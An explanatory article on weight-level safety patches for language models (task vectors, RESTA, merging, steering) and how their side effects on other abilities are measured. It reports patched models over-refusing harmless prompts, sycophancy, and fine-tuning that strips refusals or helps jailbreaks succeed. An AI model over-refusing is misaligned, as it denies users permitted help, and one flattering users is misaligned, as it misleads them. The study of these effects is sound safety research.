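# Which abilities language models lose when safety patches are applied to their weights

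## What a safety patch is and how its side effects are measured

A safety patch is a direct change to a trained language model's weights that makes the model behave more safely without another full round of training. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. A patch adds to these numbers, subtracts from them, or averages them with another model's weights. The arithmetic takes seconds, and the result is a model file that runs like any other.

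Most patches repair damage from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples such as medical questions or computer code. Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning tends to make the models refuse less often, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing repairs, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless material from up to five subjects, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused harmful requests less often than before. The worst case was a small model from Meta's Llama family, whose average refusal rate fell from 78% to 14% after training on code. A simple weight patch brought it back to 68%.

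The model also uses the same weights to do arithmetic, follow formatting requests and write Hindi. A safety patch that changes them may therefore cause collateral damage, which is an unintended loss of some other ability or good behaviour.

### Weights, activations and LoRA

A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer transforms these lists and passes them on. The numbers in transit are the activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Much of the work inside a layer consists of multiplying the incoming activations by a weight matrix W and adding a fixed vector b, the bias:

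h_out = W h_in + b

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer resources because it freezes W and trains only a small correction, ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million entries. A LoRA correction of rank 16 (B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows) has 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of that. Adding BA to W after training gives a normal weight matrix, so a patch can operate on a LoRA update directly, as it can on any other weight change.

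### Task vectors and patch strength

Most patches rest on an idea from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take the weights of a model after fine-tuning and subtract, entry by entry, the weights it had before. The difference is the task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model written as one long list. Anyone can then add the vector to a model of the same architecture, multiplied by a number λ, the patch strength:

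θ' = θ + λτ

If the receiving model is θ_start and λ is 1, the sum is the fine-tuned model. With any other receiving model or λ, the sum is usually a set of weights that no training run produced, and only testing can show how it behaves. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values on data set aside for this purpose.

A made-up model with two weights shows what λ does. Suppose the model computes a refusal score, w₁a + w₂b, and refuses when the score reaches 1. The input a is 1 if a request asks for help in hurting someone, and b is 1 if it mentions a dangerous chemical. Safety training changed a related model's weights from (0.5, 0.1) to (1.1, 0.5), so the task vector is (0.6, 0.4). The model to be patched has weights (0.2, 0.2). At λ = 0.5, its patched weights are (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4), or (0.5, 0.4). A request for help with a poisoning has a = 1 and b = 1, and a chemistry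 student's question has a = 0 and b = 1.

| λ | Patched weights | Poisoning request | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no patch) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4, answers | 0.2, answers |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9, answers | 0.4, answers |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| 2 | (1.4, 1.0) | 2.4, refuses | 1.0, refuses |

The patch fails at half strength and works at full strength (λ = 1). At double strength, the model also refuses the student's chemistry question, which is over-refusal. The side effect has already begun at λ = 1, where the question's score has tripled, but a tester who recorded only answers and refusals would not notice it. The toy example is misleading in that its scores rise linearly with λ, because it performs a single multiplication. A real model passes its activations through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so doubling λ does not necessarily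 double the scores.

### Ways of making a patch

The simplest patch adds a safety vector to a model's weights, but that vector is hard to isolate. In principle, it is the weights of a safety-trained model minus the weights of the same model before safety training. But developers usually train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference contains both. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, addressed this with a method called RESTA. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which reliably refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers to remove its safety behavior. They then subtracted the resulting weights from the original weights to get the safety vector. They added this vector at strength 0.5 to versions of the original model that they had fine-tuned with LoRA on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics.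 On HarmfulQA, a question set not used to make the vector, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.2% to 5.9%.

Adding "safe minus spoiled" is the same as subtracting "spoiled minus safe", so Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, describe RESTA as the removal of a harmful task vector. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, also subtract a vector learned from harmful data, but they first trim it by setting all but the largest-magnitude entries to zero. On the Llama-2 chat model, the share of AdvBench harmful requests that got through fell from 19.8% to 12.9% with the trimmed vector and rose to 21.7% with the untrimmed one.

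Learning the vector from harmful data does not isolate safety either. According to *LSSF* (2026), such a vector mixes a drift away from safety with a component that lowers performance on general tasks. The paper proposes extracting only the low-rank safety part. A vector from ordinary alignment training also includes instruction-following habits, and one from harmful fine-tuning includes whatever else that fine-tuning disrupted. This is one plausible source of the entanglement between safety and other abilities.

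Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. For safety, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) mixes a fine-tuned model θ_t with the aligned model θ_base from which it came:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_t

The right-hand side equals θ_t − (1 − λ)(θ_t − θ_base), so the merge subtracts a share of the fine-tuning's task vector. This can weaken the newly learned skill along with the newly acquired harmful behavior. A larger λ means a weaker patch in this formula but a stronger one in RESTA.

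Merging also requires the models to descend from the same original model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that two networks can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, so averaging two independently trained networks blends unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point keep their units in the same order. They also stay close together, which matters because the standard bound on an averaged model's extra error grows with the square of the distance between the two. Djuhera and colleagues reduce the disturbance further by merging only the layers where the fine-tuning update points away from the safe direction.

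*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies projection to the update itself. For each layer, it computes the difference V between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model, and treats the directions in V as the safe ones. It projects the layer's LoRA update onto those directions and uses the projected version if its similarity to the original falls below a set threshold. This threshold serves the same purpose as λ in other methods. A good balance of safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

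A hard projection discards everything outside the chosen directions, including parts of the update that may have held the new skill. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore shrinks those parts instead of deleting them. It splits each update into four parts, depending on whether they lie within the safe directions on the input side, the output side, both or neither. It keeps the part within both intact and shrinks each of the other three more the larger it is relative to the intact part.

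### Activation steering and its relation to weight edits

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the usual recipe: choose a concept, find its direction v by comparing the model's activations on contrasting prompts, and add that direction at chosen layers during generation:

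h' = h + αv

Steering towards refusal would involve contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. The number α is the patch strength, which was written earlier with a different letter. Switching off the addition restores the original model immediately, whereas undoing a weight edit requires a copy of the old weights.

Seth and colleagues exclude steering from their comparisons of weight patches because it produces no repaired model file and so is relevant to a different deployment question. That is reasonable for someone choosing a tool, but the distinction matters less for studying side effects, because some steering is equivalent to a weight edit. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the steered output of a layer as W h_in + b + αv. This is the same as the output of an unsteered layer whose bias is b + αv instead of b. If the layer has no bias, the edit has to add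 one.

Some methods remove a direction instead of adding one. Let d be a vector of length 1. The product dᵀh is the amount of h that lies along d, so h' = h − d(dᵀh) is h with that amount taken out. If h comes from a weight matrix, h = Wz, then, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets out, substitution gives

h' = Wz − ddᵀWz = (I − ddᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Replacing W by (I − ddᵀ)W has exactly the same effect as editing the output of that matrix at every step. In two dimensions with d = (1, 0), the replacement sets the first row of W to zero and leaves the second row as it was. Safety patches can exploit the same link between directions and weights: *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the refusal direction of an aligned model and writes it into the weights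 of a fine-tuned descendant.

This equivalence does not hold for several common kinds of steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vector only at the last token of the prompt, which no fixed bias can do because a bias acts on every token of every prompt. For the same reason, a fixed bias cannot reproduce the conditional methods in the catalogue of Seth and colleagues, in which a gate applies the steering only when the prompt meets a learned condition. Hazra and colleagues, who steer as well as patch, add their vector and then rescale the activations to restore the activations' original overall length. The rescaling factor depends on the activations, so no fixed bias or matrix can reproduce this step.

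Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, state that a linear layer can absorb a steering rule exactly when the rule is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. They also point out an obstacle for matrix-type steering of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Part of that total bypasses the layer without passing through any weight matrix, so there are no weights to edit there.

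A weight change is only loosely equivalent to a steering vector. A change ΔW shifts the activations by ΔW h, which varies with the prompt, while a constant steering vector adds the same shift for every prompt. A patch like RESTA also alters many layers at once. Steering experiments are therefore mostly an analogy for safety patches, though one with some experimental support. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of direct weight edits, LoRA updates and steering vectors in two models of 7 and 9 billion weights. With all three methods, the model's ability to produce a valid answer peaked near zero strength and declined as the strength grew in either direction. However, they edited one layer at a time and measured ability by the probability that the model gave to a pair of prepared answers, which is quite different from patching a whole model and scoring it on mathematics problems.

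Values of α from different papers cannot be compared without knowing the lengths of the vectors they multiply. *Steering Awareness* does not rescale its vectors to a common length, so the same α produces a larger change when the vector is longer. A code example from Seth and colleagues uses a multiplier of 20, while Zhu and Khalili try values from 0.5 to 2 in one of their experiments, but the larger multiplier does not necessarily mean a larger change. The same is true of λ, because task vectors also differ in size.

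### Scoring a side effect

To measure collateral damage, researchers run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed marking scheme, on the model before and after the patch:

side effect = score of the patched model − score of the unpatched model

The tests before and after the patch must use the same questions, prompts and method of generating answers. A negative change in score is a loss, except for perplexity, where lower is better. Nearly every paper uses the same few well-known benchmarks.

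| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, through four-option exam questions in 57 subjects from school to professional level |
| ARC | School science, through multiple-choice questions; the "Challenge" part holds the harder ones |
| HellaSwag | Common sense, through choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene |
| GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic, through grade-school word problems |
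| IFEval | Obedience to checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required format |
| Perplexity | Prediction of unseen text; a value of 16 is like guessing among 16 equally likely next tokens |

The result of the subtraction depends heavily on which model counts as unpatched. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on GSM8K, which raised its score on that benchmark from 54.6% to 77.0%. After a RESTA patch, the score fell to 56.3%. That is 20.7 points below the fine-tuned model, which received the patch, but 1.7 points above the original. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is the right one for measuring collateral damage because it isolates the patch's effect, whereas the comparison with the original also includes the effect of fine-tuning.

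The choice of benchmark matters as much. In the same experiment, MMLU and IFEval each fell by only 0.8 points, so a paper that reported only those two scores would have hidden the loss of nearly everything the model had learned from fine-tuning. IFEval can also show large losses. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues applied RESTA to a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average IFEval score fell from 83.0% to 66.5%, below the model's 73.6% before fine-tuning, while ARC-Challenge fell only from 73.4% to 71.2%.

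A benchmark can also fail to show a loss because it is too hard for the model. Djuhera and colleagues report 23.6% on MMLU for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their patched versions score between 22.9% and 23.5%, and these small differences provide almost no information about lost knowledge. The low scores may well be due to the test set-up, since Zhu and Khalili measured about 47% on a Llama-2-7B model even with steering switched on.

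Safety scores need to be read alongside a measure of ability, because a broken model often produces nothing harmful. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. Another method, which trained the model to do badly on toxic text, eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so Seth and colleagues separately report refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

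Ilharco and colleagues also tested a random vector of the same size as the patch, a control that later studies would do well to copy. In GPT-2, perplexity stayed at 16.4 with the random vector, so the small increase caused by the patch came from its direction. But in their largest image classifier, the random vector and the real one each lowered accuracy on a control task from 75.5% to 72.9%, which suggests that any change of that size would have lowered accuracy about as much.

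It also matters whether a percentage is a relative loss or a drop in percentage points. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA reduced performance by an average of 2.41% in their LoRA experiments. Recalculating from their scores shows that this is a relative loss, and that the average drop is 0.77 percentage points. More than half of the relative loss comes from one programming benchmark, where the score fell from 15.85% to 14.63%, a change small enough to need a statistical test. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a patched model can answer just as many questions correctly but be more confident in its wrong answers. Detecting this requires a separate measure, such as expected calibration error.

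## The view that safety can be added without harming the rest

Many researchers who build safety patches believe that a model's refusals depend on a small part of its weights, largely separate from the parts it uses for arithmetic, code or general knowledge. A patch that changes only this part should restore safety and leave the other abilities intact. On this view, a patch that harms other abilities was badly made, because its safety vector contained something besides safety that a better method would have filtered out.

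Bhardwaj and colleagues report that a chat model that has lost its refusals through brief harmful training remains about as helpful as before. This makes it plausible that safety can also be restored with little effect on the model's other abilities.

### From less toxic text to a theory of separate tasks

The first evidence came when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxic task vector from GPT-2 Large, which cut its toxic outputs by a factor of six while barely raising its perplexity. They had made the vector by fine-tuning the model on public comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Fine-tuning the original model on inoffensive comments instead did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

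Perplexity on Wikipedia text was the only check on the language model's other abilities, and it could easily miss a loss of skill at following instructions or solving multi-step problems. This was reasonable in 2022, since GPT-2 Large was too weak for most of the benchmarks researchers now use.

The same paper reports a more suggestive pattern in CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. Task vectors for different image tasks were nearly at right angles to each other in the space of weights. The largest overlaps were between similar tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. A model with two task vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight vectors added, it kept 91.2%, so there was still some interference, which grew with the number of tasks.

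Orthogonal vectors can still interfere. If a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and both weights start at 1, adding the vector (1, 0) to the weights doubles the output, and so does adding (0, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, but adding both quadruples the output, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is present.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what has to be true for task vectors not to interfere. Suppose that task 1 has inputs D₁ and task 2 has inputs D₂, with no overlap between them. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Task arithmetic works perfectly if

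f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) for x in D₁

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂) for x in D₂

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for every other x

This property is called weight disentanglement. If D₁ consists of harmful requests and D₂ of mathematics problems, a disentangled safety vector changes the model's answers to the harmful requests but not to the mathematics problems.

Real models meet the condition only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error. For each task, they take the model with that task's vector and measure the share of inputs on which its answer changes when the other task's vector is added. The error is the sum of the two shares. If adding a safety vector changed the answers to 3 of 100 mathematics problems, and adding a mathematics vector changed the decisions on 5 of 100 harmful requests, the error would be 0.08.

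In a CLIP model, the error was small near the starting weights and grew once the strengths of both task vectors exceeded 1. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so pre-training must create it. The network also does not have to behave linearly to have this property, although earlier researchers had supposed that it did. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the smallest CLIP model with a linear approximation and added eight task vectors, average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original model.

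Training can strengthen weight disentanglement. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model and then subtracting a task vector to make it forget a task reduced accuracy on that task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on a control task was almost the same with both methods. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies a condition that guarantees disentanglement and also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal. The condition is impractical to enforce, so the method trains for orthogonality instead, which improved several kinds of task arithmetic.

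This theory supports safety patches only by analogy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers, where a photograph of a car and a handwritten digit are plainly different inputs. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask almost the same question. Disentanglement is also defined by which outputs change, not by how good they are, so a perfectly disentangled model can still perform badly on a task.

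A later experiment on a larger model shows how supporters of this view deal with failures. According to *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain task vectors did not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B, because the toxic vector shared components with the vectors for other tasks. Subtracting enough of it to remove the toxicity would also have harmed reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers compared the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and removed the components it shared with them. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

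### RESTA and the assumption of a single safety direction

RESTA applies task arithmetic to models that have lost their safety in fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning makes two changes to an aligned model, one that adds the new skill and one that removes some safety:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + δ_skill − cδ_safe

Here δ_safe is the safety vector and c is the unknown amount of safety that the model has lost. Adding the safety vector at patch strength λ gives

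θ_patched = θ_aligned + δ_skill − (c − λ)δ_safe

If λ equals c, the last term vanishes, and the model has both its new skill and its old safety. A smaller λ leaves some of the damage in place, and a larger one overshoots. The equation assumes that every kind of fine-tuning damages safety along the same direction, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accordingly used the same vector for all five of their fine-tuning subjects. (They made one version for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning.)

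Some tests also used DARE, which sets a random 30% of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. The idea is that many of these changes are redundant, and that removing some leaves more room for the safety vector to work.

The safety gains were large. Averaged over three sets of harmful questions and all five kinds of fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The reported losses were small, and almost nonexistent for the fully fine-tuned models:

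| Fine-tuning data | Ability test | Before RESTA | After RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | XCOPA (common sense) | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi | XNLI (inference between sentences) | 43.17 | 42.97 |
| English | COPA (common sense) | 90 | 90 |
| Code | HumanEval (short programs) | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 31.39 | 31.84 |

The average change is a loss of less than 0.1 points. But each model had only one test, in the subject of its own fine-tuning, so this table would not show whether the mathematics model, for example, had become much worse at following instructions.

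Other groups have had less success with RESTA. *LSSF* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. RESTA lowered the model's accuracy from 63% to 25%, and the model still refused only 33% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell only from 68% to 63%. *LSSF* added the safety vector at full strength, twice the setting that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which may explain part of the loss.

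In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the strength of a safety patch on two models, one trained on harmful answers and the other trained to summarise conversations. They patched both models at the same strength each time, as a company serving many customers might. Going from a weak patch to a strong one raised the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4%, but lowered the second model's summary score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

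The results are also poor when a model has no lost safety to restore. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, applied RESTA with DARE to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Average ability fell only from 40.35 to 39.39, but the model refused 66% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming in the XSTest test, up from 8%. In RESTA's equation c is 0 here, so any patch overshoots, which would explain the over-refusal. It does not explain why jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, succeeded more often after the patch, at 39.75% instead of 24%.

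### Filtering the safety vector

Supporters of the view can accept all these failures, because they blame the contents of the vector. If it mixes safety with unwanted changes, the obvious next step is to separate the two. LSSF does so with a projection, which it applies to one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Make an ordinary safety vector, Δ, in the same way as for RESTA, from 500 harmful questions with harmful answers.
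2. Feed the aligned model 128 other harmful questions with safe refusals, and record the outputs of W.
3. Find the directions in which these outputs vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank directions by their importance. Put the leading directions in the columns of a matrix U.
4. Compute UUᵀΔ, which keeps only the part of the safety vector that moves outputs along those directions.
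5. Multiply the result by a patch strength and add it to the fine-tuned model.

In two dimensions, if the only leading direction is (1, 0), step 4 keeps the first row of Δ and sets the second to zero.

On the Yahoo Answers task where RESTA did badly, the filtered vector raised refusals of AdvBench requests from 4% to 100%, and accuracy went from 63% to 64%. On a harder task, writing answers to medical questions in Chinese, BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference answers) fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42.

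A separate experiment on general abilities provides the best evidence for the whole view. The team used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which made it safer but seriously damaged its other abilities. They then filtered the weight changes from this training and added the filtered changes to the original model.

| Test | Original model | After safety training | Original plus filtered patch |
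|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests refused | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.14 | 67.28 | 69.18 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.79 | 82.56 | 83.78 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 59.20 | 56.80 | 60.40 |
| BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks) | 68.29 | 31.42 | 68.20 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.65 | 45.79 | 82.42 |

The last two columns have the same refusal rate, so the changes that badly lowered the BBH and IFEval scores did not contribute to refusal. Judged only by MMLU and GSM8K, the model in the middle column would seem to have lost two points at most, so headline benchmarks can miss large losses in other abilities. The team repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning and reported a similar recovery. But in those results, the original model, the safety-trained model and a third model made with DARE all score exactly 69.14 on MMLU. Three different sets of weights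 are unlikely to get identical scores, and this may be a copying error, so the LoRA results are safer to rely on.

LSSF also argues mathematically that the filter removes only harmful side effects. It assumes that the changes that suppress general abilities have no effect on safety, and concludes that these changes will not be among the leading directions. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the claim depends on the experiments.

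The experiments also do not show that the safety part is especially small. The number of directions that LSSF keeps depends on a threshold between 0 and 1. At normal strength, the refusal rate approached 100% only when the threshold was above 0.8. At 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same layer differed by more than 30%, so at least one matrix kept more than 30% of its directions. A threshold of 0.5 also worked, but only when the leading directions were multiplied by more than 2.5.

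Zhao and colleagues developed SafePatching, a method that makes two patches from the same harmful questions and answers. The first comes from training the model to make the harmful answers less likely, which improves safety but encourages over-refusal. The second comes from training it to give the harmful answers, which makes it more willing to respond to anything. Adding the two patches would mostly cancel them out, so the method is designed to keep them in different weights. It estimates which weights matter most to each patch and prioritizes those that are important for the first and unimportant for the second. It also drops a random share of both patches to limit the disturbance to the rest of the model.

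Patching Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the success rate of jailbreaks with unfamiliar harmful requests from 21% to 7.5%. Refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 8% to 3.3%. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, from 40.35 to 40.42, and the score for multi-turn conversation rose from 6.01 to 6.14 out of 10. The seven-test average could have stayed level even if the model got worse on one test and better on another. Still, the combination of better safety, less over-refusal and stable ability is rare. In the same comparison, a method that only trained against harmful answers raised XSTest refusals to 35% and cut the conversation score to 4.01.

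A simpler way to filter a vector is to make two and subtract. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite. The difference between the two sets of weights is their steering vector:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

For example, the behavior could be sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If both rounds of fine-tuning also make the model's answers shorter, that change appears in both copies and cancels out in the subtraction. The result should mostly be the difference between flattery and frankness. Contrastive weight steering changes weights, so despite the word "steering" in its name, it is closer to a safety patch than to activation steering.

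Fierro and Roger found that, before general abilities began to decline, their method often controlled behavior in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering. It also reduced sycophancy introduced by fine-tuning and restored some lost refusals, while keeping the gains on the fine-tuned task. However, they acknowledge that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. These tests don't require long answers, so they could miss many problems that a user would notice quickly.

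### Training a patch to leave other abilities alone

TRACE treats the absence of side effects as a training goal. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models cannot predict how badly any customer will damage safety, so Li and colleagues train one patch to work at many levels of damage. They alternate between two steps:

- With the patch switched off, they train the model briefly on harmful answers and ordinary tasks. This damages its safety a little more each time.
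- With the patch switched on and the model's own weights frozen, they train the patch to restore refusals and preserve good answers to ordinary tasks.

The patch is a LoRA update of rank 64. The company trains it once for each base model, then adds it to every customer's version at full strength in less than half a second.

Li and colleagues tested the TRACE patch on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning them on purely harmful data and on mixtures of harmful and useful data. The patch raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 1–20% to 94–100%. Scores for summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving GSM8K problems rose or fell by at most 1.7 points. Adding the patch to the original Llama model lowered its MMLU score from 68.30 to 67.97, which is within the margin of error of 0.37. The largest loss in any group of subjects was 1.05 points,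 in science and mathematics.

The patch also improved RESTA when Li and colleagues used it in place of RESTA's usual safety vector. At the strongest setting they tested, the share of safe answers rose from 74.4% to 97.8%, and the summary score rose from 6.3% to 46.3%. The method of adding the vector was the same, which fits the claim that the old vector's contents were the problem.

But in TRACE's control experiments, learning to refuse damaged other abilities unless the patch's training also included examples of ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues left those examples out, the patched model repeated the same tokens over and over, and its MMLU score fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Including them also protected abilities outside the training examples, such as writing database queries, but how far this protection extends is unknown.

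The patch's training data paired each harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal, so over-refusal is an obvious risk. Li and colleagues leave over-refusal and larger models to future work.

### Merging whole models

A simple merge of a fine-tuned model with its aligned original can sometimes restore abilities as well as safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* reports that merged models often refused harmful requests nearly as reliably as the original and matched or beat the fine-tuned model on reasoning, medical answers, code and tool use. Fine-tuning had also damaged instruction following in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured by IFEval, and merging restored most of it. This is to be expected, since a merge that undoes part of the fine-tuning should help with anything that fine-tuning damaged. The researchers also chose the proportions of each blend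 by checking its performance on the fine-tuned task, which favors blends that keep the new skill.

The largest example comes from a company that merged models mainly to combine skills. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion weights, more than ten times as many as any of the models patched above. Cohere trained six specialised versions of it, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long contexts and answering questions from retrieved documents. It then took a weighted average:

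θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆

The six shares add up to 1, so giving more weight to the safety model means giving less to at least one other model. Cohere merged the specialists once after supervised training, then trained six new specialists from the result and merged those.

The finished model scored 85.5% on MMLU and 90.9% on IFEval, close to leading models of a similar size, so a safety specialist can contribute to a very capable model. But the specialists affected one another when combined. Giving one a larger share usually improved performance in its own subject, while the losses in other subjects were "much less predictable". Cohere uses the term "collision" for cases where one specialist makes another worse, and its engineers looked for collisions by leaving out one specialist at a time. Even small differences in formatting could cause problems, so the engineers added some data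 from other subjects to each specialist's training to prevent collisions.

Cohere also used about 500 measurements to guide its choices, and then trained the merged model further, partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced. The final scores include the benefit of this extra training, so they can't be used to measure how much performance was lost in the merge itself. They are better evidence that a well-funded developer can manage the side effects than that there are none.

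### How far the tests reach

Supporters can also point to merges that restore calibration, sparse weight edits that improve safety in many languages, and techniques that stop steering vectors from reducing safety. The claim that the methods described earlier do little harm holds only for the abilities that were measured. None of the tests of those methods covers calibration, only Cohere's cover long contexts, and most omit over-refusal, which is one of the most likely side effects of adding refusals.

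| Work | Abilities tested | Abilities not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues, on GPT-2 | Prediction of Wikipedia text | Knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, other languages, calibration, long contexts |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Common sense in English and Chinese, inference in Hindi, code, mathematics (one test per model) | Broad knowledge, instruction following, over-refusal, calibration, long contexts |
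| Zhao and colleagues | Knowledge, common sense, reasoning, mathematics, conversation, over-refusal | Code, other languages, calibration, long contexts |
| *LSSF* | Text classification, medical answers in Chinese, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following | Over-refusal, calibration, long contexts |
| Fierro and Roger | The fine-tuned task, narrow multiple-choice tests | A broad range of general abilities |
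| Li and colleagues | Summaries, database queries, mathematics, knowledge | Instruction following, over-refusal, other languages, calibration, long contexts |
| *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* | Reasoning, medical answers, code, tool use, instruction following | Over-refusal, other languages, calibration, long contexts |
| Cohere, on the finished model | Knowledge, instruction following, tool use, many languages, code, mathematics, over-refusal, long contexts | Calibration |

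## The view that safety and other abilities are entangled

The opposing view is that no part of the model is used only for safety. Every token passes through the same matrices, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, and training adjusts those matrices for all of its goals. A weight that helps a model refuse probably helps it do something else too. A very weak patch may leave other abilities intact, but a patch strong enough to make the model noticeably safer will also change some abilities it wasn't meant to change. Filtering the safety vector can reduce this damage but not eliminate it.

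### Why small patches look free

The main theoretical argument needs only some calculus. Let L(θ) be the model's loss on one ability, such as its average surprise at the correct answers to arithmetic problems, where lower is better. If p is the patch and λ its strength, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

L(θ + λp) − L(θ) ≈ λ g·p + ½ λ² pᵀHp

The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so g·p is the slope of the loss in the direction of the patch. H is the table of second derivatives, and pᵀHp is the curvature along the patch, meaning how quickly the slope changes.

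Training moves the weights towards a point where the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) therefore approximates the change in a merged language model's loss by the curvature term alone. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) proves that this term is the whole change if the loss is perfectly quadratic and the slope is exactly zero. In that case, doubling the strength of a patch quadruples the increase in loss.

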